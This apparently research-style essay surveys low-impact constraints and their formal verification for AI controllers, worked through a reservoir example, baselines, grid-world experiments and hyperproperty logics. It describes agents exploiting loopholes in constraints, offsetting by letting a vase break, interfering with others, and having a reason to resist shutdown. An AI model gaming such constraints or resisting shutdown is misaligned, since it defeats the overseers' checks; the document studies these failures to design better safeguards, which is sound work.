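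The argument still supports a weaker claim. People use the word "harm" for many things and disagree about how to weigh them, so a formal definition has to settle some of those disagreements arbitrarily. In Young's triage example, doctors can treat either one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries, and no amount of medical data determines which choice does less harm. Young presents the related claims about learning and self-checking as conjectures, and acknowledges that others could challenge the proof's assumptions. But ambiguity about harm affects a domain-specific definition at least as much as a generic limit on change, and it doesn't indicate how much a given specification leaves out. Young recommends physical bounds on speed, force and reach, which are generic constraints.

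### Whether the world can be modeled

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) mainly argues that even a person who knows which variable is missing may not be able to model it. Dickson begins with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they had not proved that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. By that estimate, perfect verification of the code would not have reduced the other 80%.

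Biology is harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a minimal cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Data about the starting state are also scarce. A multiyear effort at Google mapped only one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that proofs about the effects of DNA would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson also argues that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the physical machine matches the design.

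Nora Ammann replies to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Like Dalrymple and colleagues, she relies on overapproximation, which means that the statements about the world in a safety proof must be true but can be loose. For example, to show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, looking only at a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometers. If no pair could let the virus in, nobody needs to simulate the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution.

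Steve Omohundro, who cowrote *Provably safe systems*, proposed a more modest goal in a comment on Ammann's post. A board of experts would approve a list of safe DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine can't make anything else. The proof would then involve no biology, which addresses Dickson's example fairly well.

Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the same post, was not persuaded. He complained that advocates cite simple, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible and the dangers of powerful AI to argue that it is important, and he called for a demonstration project. Ammann does limit the scope of the approach. She thinks it suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains, and she doesn't recommend it for chatbots.

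Her reply defends formal verification, but it gives little support to catch-all constraints. The virus test works because biologists know that a virus has to enter a cell, and Omohundro's list works because experts choose what goes on it. Ammann describes good safety specifications as "inherently context-specific". She and the critics would probably agree that the model needs a variable for the lower outlet.

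She disagrees with them about how hard it will be to find such variables. She expects AI systems to help experts write models and to search for surprising implications or counterexamples that expose a gap in a specification. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with modeling, at least until it was too late to matter. AI has since become very good at proofs, so modeling and specification now make up more of the remaining work. An AI assistant that had read about other dams might well ask which outlet the water comes from. That would cover the missing harm by adding content, as the critics recommend, and would take less work.

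### Insufficient or worthless

Most of these arguments, if they succeed, show that a generic constraint can't guarantee that no unlisted harm occurs. Shah's conflict concerns a measure that must stop every catastrophe, and Young's theorem concerns a complete specification. Neither gives reason to think that a partial constraint prevents no harm. Suppose an ordinary planner would propose 50 harmful reservoir plans, and 30 of them would change the volume or daily release by more than a limit allows. The limit would stop those 30 but not the other 20.

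That arithmetic assumes that the planner isn't looking for loopholes. Yudkowsky warns of the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which a system whose preferred plan is ruled out often chooses a similar plan that technically satisfies the constraint. A strong optimizer could replace some of the 30 blocked plans with harmful ones that the limit doesn't detect, so the constraint is more useful against careless planning than against determined search.

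A critic who calls a constraint worthless has to show that people would be no worse off without it. Yudkowsky's hurricane comes close, because a penalty that is the same for every action can't influence the choice between them. The chemical plant comes closer, because the constraint steers the system toward the toxic reaction. Designers can look for both faults before deployment by checking whether the measure gives different values to plans that obviously differ, and whether it rates a known bad plan as better than a known good one. These checks use examples people already have, so they would probably miss faults that show up only in unfamiliar plans.

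Some critics see uses for the idea outside safety specifications. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* expresses little hope that impact measures will solve the main problems of alignment, but says that understanding impact better could be very helpful. Researchers might split an AI model into an optimization procedure and an objective, use ideas about impact to verify that the procedure favors no particular goal, and then examine only the objective. Lindner and colleagues, after listing many unsolved problems, still call impact penalties "a promising idea".

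A constraint that stops 30 harmful plans out of 50 can also do damage if people trust it too much. If the dam's operators read "low impact" on a proof and stop consulting the fisheries biologist, they no longer hear from the person most likely to notice the lower outlet.

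## Which baseline to compare against

Proving that a plan is "low-impact" shows only that it stays close to some baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the size of the permitted gap. Suppose the limit of 5 on the reservoir's volume is measured against a week in which all the gates stay shut. By day 7, the baseline volume is between 500 + 7 × 8 = 556 and 500 + 7 × 12 = 584. To stay within 5 of this, the AI system's plan can release at most 5 units all week, so its volume is at least 551. The limit therefore forces the system to break the specification's ceiling of 550. If the baseline is the operator's schedule, the same limit keeps the volume between 481 and 519.

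Designers have six main candidates, and each demands something different of the world model:

| Baseline | What the model has to predict | Reservoir volume on day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Nothing, because a measurement is enough | 500 |
| The AI never deployed | What everybody else would have done all week | 486 to 514, if the operator carried on as before |
| The AI inactive from now on | What follows once the AI stops | 556 to 584, if it stops on the first day |
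| The AI inactive for one step | One day ahead, plus the later effects of that day's action | Day 6's volume plus 8 to 12 |
| The operator's policy | How the operator would respond to each situation | 486 to 514 |
| A legal or moral default | Whether anyone ends up with less than they are owed | No single figure |

### The starting state

The starting-state baseline works well in closed settings where nothing changes unless the AI system changes it, such as a folder of files that nobody else edits overnight. In other settings, it gives the system a reason to prevent changes caused by nature or other people, which is called interference.

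Krakovna and colleagues used a small grid puzzle set in a sushi restaurant to test for interference. A dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt on the way requires no extra steps. They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, then scored its behavior from 0 (undesired) to 1 (desired). The agent never saw this score.

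An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. When the baseline was the starting state, agents penalized by relative reachability or attainable utility took the customer's food and scored 0, which was worse than having no penalty. Agents with either penalty scored close to 1 under both of the inaction baselines in the experiment.

At the dam, this baseline would require the volume to stay within 5 of 500. The operator's schedule fails on the third day, when the volume could be anywhere from 494 to 506. A controller that releases the previous day's inflow each day would pass, because its volume always stays within 4 of 500. But this controller would remove any natural rise and fall of the lake, including a spring rise that nesting birds might depend on.

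### The AI never deployed, or deployed and idle

Comparing events with what would have happened without the AI avoids interference, because the customer eats the sushi in both cases. But "without the AI" has two meanings. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined that the attempt to switch the AI on had failed, while later researchers mostly assume that the AI is running and always chooses to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that these baselines differ, since the mere presence of an AI system can change its surroundings. At the dam, the operator would still be releasing 10 a day if nobody had deployed the AI, but the gates would stay shut if the AI were in charge and idle.

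Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, keep the two apart by giving the model a separate set of transition probabilities for a world with no agent in it. For the dam, those probabilities would describe the operator's actions. An agent does damage if it leaves people worse off than they would be in that world. To distinguish a broken vase from a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, which is typically far lower. If the world without the agent is worth 100 and the unrelated course of events is worth 20, an agent that leaves people with 60 has wiped out half of the difference.

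Doing nothing is a poor baseline for any task that needs continuous control. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Starting the baseline when the AI takes over from a human driver is no safer, because the car is already moving. With a dangerous baseline, the agent can also cause harm without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues note that doing nothing on a winding road always leads to a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

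The do-nothing bound in Dalrymple's original thesis could have the same flaw in the dam example. Suppose a volume above 550 floods a street. The bound counts only people whom the AI harmed and inaction would have spared. If the gates stay shut, the street floods in every case the model allows, so the bound counts nobody there. An AI that carelessly flooded the street would still meet it.

### Offsetting

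An inaction baseline that starts at the beginning of the task causes another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. If the penalty is 2 points per step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 30 points by leaving the vase where it is safe and almost nothing by putting it back on the belt. The agent therefore collects its reward, then puts the vase back and lets it break.

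An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on this puzzle. With the inaction baseline, the versions of unreachability and relative reachability that count how long each state takes to reach scored 0. Versions that ignored time and counted only losses avoided the problem. An agent can undo taking a vase off a belt, so these versions don't penalize the move and the agent has nothing to offset.

Offsetting at the dam could look like careful management while cutting the river's flow. If a fire crew needs 5 extra units on Monday, a system with a penalty on the volume gap might release 15 that day and only 5 on Tuesday, half the usual amount, to return the reservoir to its baseline. Naiff and Goel think undoing effects quickly is often desirable and rarely very harmful, but that undoing them much later can hurt people who have adapted. For example, if the lake has stood 20 units higher for a year and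 a boatyard has moved its ramp, restoring the old level would strand the boats.

### The operator's current policy

Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, though they warn that writing one takes time and isn't always possible. The dam already has such a policy in the operator's schedule. If a plan releases 11 a day, its gap from that baseline grows by 1 unit a day and exceeds the limit of 5 on the sixth day.

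Other recent proposals also let designers choose the comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the rate at which an action does harm compared with a reference action, which designers can fix in advance or take from an existing policy. Operators have a motive to choose a reference that makes their own system look less harmful. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which would charge a toll for agents' risky actions, therefore sets the safe default for every situation in the contract, so the operator can't choose one after seeing the toll.

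### Resetting the baseline at every step

Attainable-utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, in the state the agent's earlier actions have led to. This stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so putting the vase back on the belt doesn't reduce the penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, every deviation measure worked well with this baseline on both the sushi and the vase puzzles. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* adopts it for that reason, and because an agent that does nothing receives no penalty.

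The drawback is drift, because small daily deviations accumulate. Suppose the verifier compares each day's release of 11 with the operator's 10, starting from that morning's actual volume. The gap is 1 every evening, well within the limit of 5, but after 30 days the reservoir is 30 units lower than the operator would have left it. A system that used the whole allowance could release 15 a day. After a week, the reservoir would be 35 units below the operator's level, and even in the driest case its volume would be 451, just inside the specification.

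Medicine can drift in the same way when doctors judge each new treatment against the current one. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) work through a hypothetical tuberculosis case with six outcomes, ranked from worst to best: death, infection resistant to strong antibiotics, infection resistant to weak ones, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects.

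- Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest keep a latent infection.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop the infection that resists strong drugs.
- With weak antibiotics, one in six is cured without side effects and the rest develop the infection that resists weak drugs.

At least half of the patients do better with strong antibiotics than with nothing, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who follows each comparison ends up prescribing the weak drugs, yet between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients do worse with them than with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud propose comparing expected utilities, which always give a consistent ranking. The equivalent for the dam is to keep one baseline from the start, or to limit the total gap as well as the daily one.

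Another advantage of a fixed baseline is that its definition doesn't depend on what the agent does. For this reason, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* recommends it for measures that describe the world instead of the agent's own abilities. With such a measure, the agent can't evade the penalty by building a helper. The reservoir's volume is one example, since the gap is the same whoever opens the gate.

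### Effects that arrive later

A stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects. Suppose the model includes the river's level at a town two days downstream. A very large release on Monday reaches the town on Wednesday. On Wednesday, the verifier compares the actual level with what it would have been if the system had done nothing on Tuesday and finds no difference, because Monday's water was already in the river.

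An inaction rollout fixes this. After each action, the verifier simulates doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at one later step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, weighting the k-th step by (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase breaks two steps later, and one goal is worth 1 while the vase is whole. With γ = 0.9, the goal's value over the rollout is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, compared with 1 if the vase had stayed on its shelf. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for the loss of 0.81 as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

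A rollout is only as accurate as the model that produces it. In the experiments, the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, but nobody has a perfect model of a river.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe a case that rollouts handle badly even with a perfect model. An agent has to open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is what happens by default, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. If the penalty is 10 points and closing the door takes away 1 more, the agent loses 10 points by leaving it open and 11 by closing it. With a baseline fixed at the start, closing the door avoids the 10-point penalty, so the agent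 closes it.

Lindner and colleagues raise a related difficulty. In a rollout of inaction, the agent does nothing after its current action, so the rollout leaves out a jumping agent's plan to land. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead. This is harder to model, because the model has to predict the results of everything the agent might do later rather than the results of doing nothing.

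A verifier that has the whole plan in advance can avoid rollouts by comparing the complete week with a complete baseline week. This catches every delayed effect in the model that arrives by day 7. Naiff and Goel describe such a fixed window as a possible middle ground. The window allows offsetting within it and misses later effects, such as a release on the last day that reaches the town two days later.

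### Future tasks with a reference agent

The 2020 paper on future tasks returns to a baseline that starts at the beginning of the task. Besides its ordinary reward, the agent gets credit for being able to complete an unknown future task, which is always to reach some particular state. If the agent would need n steps to reach that state, the credit is γⁿ. Breaking a vase makes every state with a whole vase unreachable and so reduces the credit.

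Used alone, this rule encourages the agent to interfere, because a customer who eats the sushi makes every state with the sushi unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an environment with two states that changes permanently from the first to the second unless the agent stops it. With γ = 0.99, the agent prevents the change unless a task that needs the second state is at least 100 times as likely as one that needs the first.

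Their solution adds an imaginary reference agent, which starts from the state the baseline policy would have reached by now. Both agents head for the goal, and the real agent gets credit only when both have reached it, so the credit is γ to the power of the larger number of steps. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs 5 steps. A real agent that needs 3 steps gets 0.59, the same as if it needed 5, so it gets no extra credit for being better placed than the default. One that needs 8 steps gets 0.43. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the real agent gets zero credit whatever it does, so it has no reason to save the sushi.

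They also define an agent as having an incentive to interfere if some policy scores higher than the baseline policy on the extra reward alone, without the task reward. They prove that their method never creates this incentive in a deterministic environment.

They tested the method on the sushi puzzle and on four puzzles with possible side effects: a vase on the shortest path, a box that can get stuck in a corner, and two in which the agent collects coins among boxes. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode:

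| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
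| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The baseline removed nearly all the interference and made no difference to side effects, as the theory predicts. The experimenters set the weight on the extra reward to the highest value that still let the agent do its task. A designer could do the same without a hidden score, so this is a fairer test than their earlier one. But the approximate method, the only one that could handle the largest puzzle, still caused about one side effect per episode there.

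Random events complicate the comparison. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and keep the vase intact in the other 90%, so the comparison has to use the same random outcomes for the agent and the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to do this outside a simulation. A verifier's world model is a simulation, and Dalrymple's do-nothing bound already runs both controllers under the same random outcome ω. The proof can therefore make this comparison, if the model describes the randomness correctly.

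A baseline fixed at the start also brings back offsetting, both useful (closing the door) and harmful (putting the vase back on the belt). Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding every state in which the task's result still holds, such as every step with the vase off the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore other side effects, that some tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist shutdown. They propose using a causal graph of the environment to let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This seems the most promising idea for formal work, because a world model can include such a graph. However, they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a goal state.

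### What people are owed

A definition of harm also needs a baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines the harm of an action as the expected gain in a person's utility if the agent had taken a default action instead, counting only the cases in which the person would have been better off.

In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. Measured against no treatment, the first does no harm, and the second has a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without it. This assumes that the second treatment kills patients at the same rate whether or not they would have survived untreated. A trial can't check this assumption, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Its results would be consistent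 with any harm from 0 to 0.2.

Whether an action counts as harmful can depend on the default it is compared with. A doctor who withholds the safer treatment does no harm compared with giving no treatment, but does a harm of 0.3 compared with following clinical guidelines that require it. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They treat it as part of the question, just as asking whether a drug works means asking what it works better than. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also measures an AI system's harm relative to a default decision.

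Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping golf clubs he had thought of giving him, because Robin had no claim to them. If Robin has been his caddy for years and received new clubs every season, the default changes, and keeping the clubs does harm him. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength that people can disagree about the default, since the definition then shows exactly where they disagree.

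The dam's operator might have a legal duty to release at least 6 units a day. Against that default, a release of 6 harms nobody, even though the river has always received 10. The people who fish could reply, as the caddy could, that years of receiving 10 have made 10 the default. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers and colleagues, 2022) also defines the amount of harm, as the shortfall from the lower of the default and the best alternative outcome. If utility is the day's release, a release of 4 does a harm of 6 − 4 = 2 when 10 was possible, and a harm of 5 − 4 = 1 in a drought that allows at most 5. A verifier can check such a rule without predicting what the operator would have done, but the rule covers only written entitlements, so it is a domain-specific property.

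Beckers and colleagues object to using a default action as the baseline because the default action itself can then never count as harmful. If a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a severe allergic reaction, using standard care as the default gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone asking whether the drug itself did harm should compare it with no treatment. The objection matters for the dam because an AI that copies the operator's schedule exactly will always have zero deviation, even if that schedule is slowly killing the fishery.

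### When the baseline itself has gaps

Every baseline except the starting state is a prediction by the same partial model that describes the AI's plan, so a missing variable can corrupt both sides of the comparison. Suppose that, every spring, the operator also opens a small side gate by hand to fill a wetland, and the model records only x, w and u. The AI takes over, releases 10 a day and matches the baseline, but the wetland dries out because the gate stays shut. The "current practice" baseline includes only the parts of current practice that somebody wrote into the model. Leaving people in charge of everything outside the model would help here if the operator still visits the dam to open the gate.

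A baseline can also hide harm. If the baseline is to keep all the gates shut, the riverbed below the dam is dry all week, but a system that does the same has a deviation of zero. If the baseline is the operator's schedule, a limit can block a remedy for damage that the schedule already causes. For example, if a biologist asks for 4 extra units a day to revive the fishery, the gap reaches 8 on the second day, which breaks the limit of 5.

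The model may also leave out how people would have reacted. In the three-day storm of 30 a day, a limit tied to the operator's written schedule forces the AI to keep the volume above 550. A real operator would probably notice the storm and open the gates to 20 after the first day, so the volume would reach only 540. Any plan within 5 of that is safe. The operator's likely behavior is a better baseline than the written schedule, but using it requires a model of the operator.

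People also react to the AI itself. If the agency lets its night staff go once the system has worked well for a year, a baseline in which the AI stops and the operator takes over is no longer realistic, because no operator is there at night. Armstrong and Levinstein's sealed box doesn't help here, because an AI can't run a reservoir from inside one.

Other people's reactions can cancel the damage an action does. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started, so the total effect of the theft is zero. To count the theft as harm, Richens and colleagues measure only the effects that don't pass through other people's choices. Similarly, if the AI at the dam cuts the river's flow by 2 units a day, the town might buy the same amount elsewhere. If the constraint measures the town's water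 supply, the deviation is then zero, although the town now pays for water it used to get from the river.

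## Whether a verifier can check the constraint

A low-impact constraint compares two courses of events, at most one of which will happen. Whatever baseline the designers choose, the verifier must examine both at once. Security researchers faced this problem decades ago when they defined what it means for a program not to leak a secret, and a verifier of impact limits can use many of their tools.

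### Why one trajectory isn't enough

A verifier can check that the reservoir's volume stays between 450 and 550 by examining each possible trajectory separately. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a requirement a trace property. Formally, a trace property is a set of trajectories, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's trajectories belong to the set.

Whether a deviation limit is met, by contrast, depends on a second trajectory, the one the operator would have produced in the same weather. Suppose the volume after four days is 492. If 8 units flowed in each day, the operator's schedule would also have left 492, and the deviation is zero. If 12 flowed in each day, the schedule would have left 508, and the deviation is 16.

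A requirement on a whole set of trajectories is a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets, each containing all the trajectories of one acceptable system. A standard example is noninterference, a security policy under which commands from high-clearance users must not affect anything low-clearance users can observe. Detecting a leak requires comparing two runs, one with the secret commands and one without. An impact limit has much the same structure, with the AI system in place of the high-clearance user and the river in place of the low-clearance user. A tolerance of 5 amounts to allowing a small leak.

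Verification is easier when finite evidence can prove a violation. A safety property, in the technical sense, forbids an event that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. Clarkson and Schneider extend the idea to groups of runs. In a k-safety hyperproperty, k finite runs are always enough to prove a violation. The reservoir's limit is 2-safety because one AI run and one baseline run prove a violation if they have the same inflow and a gap above 5 on some day.

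A limit on the average gap over all runs would be harder to check. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar rule, that the mean response time over all executions must stay below one second. No finite set of observations can prove a violation, because enough fast responses could still bring the mean down. An engineer who wants a simple proof should therefore limit the gap in every run.

### Running two copies of the model

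The standard method is self-composition. The verifier joins two copies of a system into one system, whose state is a pair of states, and checks an ordinary safety property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works for every k-safety hyperproperty, using k copies. The same construction can pair two different systems, which an impact limit needs because the AI system controls the dam in only one of them.

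For the reservoir, the pair consists of the volume under the AI system's plan and the volume under the operator's schedule, with the same inflow in both. As in the earlier calculation, the inflow cancels, so the verifier needs to track only the gap d between the two volumes. It starts at 0 and follows

d(t+1) = d(t) + 10 − u(t)

Suppose the AI system proposes to release 12, 12, 8, 8, 10, 10 and 10:

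| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gap d at the end of the day | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap never exceeds 4 in either direction, so the plan stays within the limit of 5. The verifier did seven additions. Checking every possible week separately would have meant 78,125 cases, even if inflow could only be a whole number from 8 to 12.

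If a controller decides each release as it goes, the verifier has no schedule to add up, so it needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The statement "d is between −5 and 5" works as an invariant if tomorrow's gap, d + 10 − u, also falls in that range, which happens exactly when u is between d + 5 and d + 15. A controller that obeys this rule stays within the limit for any number of days, and the verifier only has to check one day to prove it. The dam can always comply, because d + 5 is never below 0 and d + 15 is never above 20. The controller can work out d from its own release log.

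All of this depends on giving both runs the same inflow. If the inflows can differ, they can differ by 4 units every day, and two runs of the operator's schedule can end the week 28 units apart, at 514 and 486. They would exceed the limit of 5 on the second day. A verifier that doesn't require the inflows to match will therefore reject every plan, including current practice.

Self-composition also squares the number of states in the model. With whole-number volumes from 450 to 550, the reservoir has 101 states and the pair has 10,201. A model with a million states becomes a pair with a trillion. The reservoir model avoids this increase because subtracting one volume from the other leaves a single number, d, with 11 permitted whole-number values. This works only if both runs respond to inflow identically. If water spilled over a crest at 550, the inflow would no longer cancel on days when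 the reservoir was full in only one run, and the verifier would have to track both volumes.

### The constraint as a formula

An automatic tool needs the constraint in a formal language. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a common one, describes a single trajectory with operators such as G, "at every step". Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds names for trajectories and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there exists"). The reservoir's limit becomes

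∀π. ∀π′. ( ai_π ∧ base_π′ ∧ G(w_π = w_π′) ) → G( |x_π − x_π′| ≤ 5 )

For every run π under the AI system and every run π′ under the operator's schedule, if the inflows match at every step, the volumes stay within 5 of each other at every step. HyperLTL works only with true-or-false statements, so "≤ 5" is shorthand for a list of permitted pairs of values, which has 1,081 pairs for the 101 volumes.

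*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the tools. For formulas that use only ∀ quantifiers, the model checker MCHyper builds several copies of a circuit and adds a small monitor circuit that detects violations. EAHyper can determine whether one such formula implies another, which would help if a regulator and a designer had written the same limit in different ways.

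### When the baseline is a range

A real operator doesn't release exactly 10 every day. Suppose the records support only the claim that the operator releases between 8 and 12. If the AI system's run has to stay within 5 of every possible baseline run, nothing passes. Even a steady 10 can differ from the baseline by 2 a day, which makes 6 by the third day. The natural repair is to require one nearby baseline run for each AI run:

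∀π. ∃π′. ai_π → ( base_π′ ∧ G(w_π = w_π′) ∧ G( |x_π − x_π′| ≤ 5 ) )

A plan that releases 12.5 a day now passes, because an operator who released 12 would be only 3.5 away by the end of the week. A plan that releases 13 a day fails on the sixth day.

A designer could easily overlook how lenient this version is. A system that releases 12 units every day for a month has a gap of zero, because the operator could have done the same, but it leaves the lake 60 units lower than an operator who averages 10 units a day would. The constraint permits more as uncertainty about the baseline grows.

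Its proofs can also fail when engineers improve their models. Removing possible behaviors from a model never breaks a proof of a trace property, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break proofs of some hyperproperties. Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily. Its possible outputs don't depend on the secret, but a version that always outputs the secret bit leaks it completely. Similarly, if the engineers learn that the operator never releases more than 10, the plan of 12.5 a day no longer has a nearby baseline run, and its proof fails. Limits that cover every pair of runs don't have this problem.

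The closest existing work to a general deviation limit comes from the study of cheating software. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) defines a formal test to catch programs like Volkswagen's, which controlled diesel emissions properly only under conditions close to the laboratory test's. The baseline is the program's behavior on standard test inputs. A program is "robustly clean" if, whenever an input is within distance κᵢ of a standard input, the two outputs are within κₒ of each other.

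In the toy engine, the throttle can be set as high as 2, and the laboratory tests cover settings up to 1. The honest program emits half the throttle setting. The cheating program does the same up to 1, but above that it emits half the square of the setting. It therefore emits 0.5 at a setting of 1 and 2 at a setting of 2. This difference of 1.5 exceeds the permitted κₒ of 1, whereas the honest program's emissions never differ by more than 1.

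A more realistic version lets emissions vary randomly by 10%, so the same input can produce several outputs, and each possible output of one run needs a close match in the other. The formulas then combine ∀ and ∃, which MCHyper doesn't accept, so D'Argenio and colleagues replaced "some matching run" with "every matching run" by hand and raised κₒ to 1.1 to leave room for the variation. The honest program passed this stricter test. The replacement works well when the random variation is small compared with the tolerance. It would fail for the operator who releases between 8 and 12, because after three days the variation in the baseline alone exceeds the tolerance of 5.

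D'Argenio and colleagues give a generic definition, but they treat the distances, the tolerances and the list of standard inputs as a contract that somebody has to supply. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) notes that the logic also restricts the choice of distance. The 2017 formulas compare only the current values of two runs. A distance can also take into account a fixed number of earlier steps, but this makes the model exponentially larger.

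A more general way to prove that a nearby run exists is to treat the problem as a game. One player advances the AI run one step at a time, and the other answers each step with a step of the baseline run. If the second player has a strategy that always keeps the gap within 5, the constraint holds. For the operator who releases between 8 and 12, the strategy is to copy the AI system's release as closely as that range allows.

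The game can fail to verify a system that satisfies the constraint, because the second player can't see the future. Suppose the operator decides on Monday to release either 8 or 12 a day all week. The AI system releases 10 on Monday and Tuesday, then switches to 8 or 12 depending on Wednesday's inflow. Every finished week has a matching baseline with a gap of at most 4. But a player who has to choose on Monday may guess wrong, and the gap then reaches 8 on Wednesday. According to Finkbeiner, the method becomes complete with the addition of "prophecy variables", which carry information about the rest of the AI run.

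### Adding probabilities

HyperLTL can't express how likely a run is. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, introduced a logic that compares probabilities across copies of a Markov chain, a model with finitely many states and fixed odds for each next state. An engineer could write

∀σ. ∀σ′. (ai_σ ∧ base_σ′) → P(F flood_σ) − P(F flood_σ′) ≤ 0.001

Here σ and σ′ are starting states, P is a probability and F means "at some point". The AI system may raise the chance of a flood by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

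In this logic, an impact limit on the difference between two totals lets floods the AI system prevents offset floods it causes. Dalrymple's do-nothing bound avoids this by comparing the two runs under the same weather.

HyperPCTL also runs its copies independently, so they don't share random events. Suppose inflow is 8 or 12 each day with equal odds, and an engineer asks for the probability that two copies of the operator's schedule stay within 5 of each other. The gap changes each day by −4, 0 or 4, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The chance of staying within the limit all week is about 40%, so current practice has about a 60% chance of violating an impact limit measured against itself. The engineer can fix this by building the pair by hand as a single chain in which one random draw sets the inflow to both reservoirs. An ordinary probabilistic model checker can then analyze this chain,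 and the probability of a violation falls to zero.

Some models, such as Markov decision processes, contain both probabilities and open choices. A scheduler is a rule that settles those choices, such as a controller's policy. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extends HyperPCTL to these models and shows why they are difficult. In one example, a scheduler can either move to a target state or wait at each step. If it moves with the same positive probability at every step, it eventually reaches the target with probability one. Only a scheduler that remembers whether it has already had its chance to move can reach the target with probability exactly one half. A verifier that considers only schedulers without memory can therefore miss behavior that a real controller could produce.

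### What a computer can decide

The results below use standard complexity classes. A problem in NL is about as hard as finding a path through the model. PSPACE problems need memory that grows polynomially with the model's size, and known methods for the hardest of them can take exponential time.

| Problem | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check a HyperLTL formula on a finite model | Every AI run is near every baseline run | NL-complete |
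| Check a HyperLTL formula on a finite model | Every AI run is near some baseline run | PSPACE-complete |
| Check a HyperLTL formula on a finite model | More switches between ∀ and ∃ | One more exponential for each switch |
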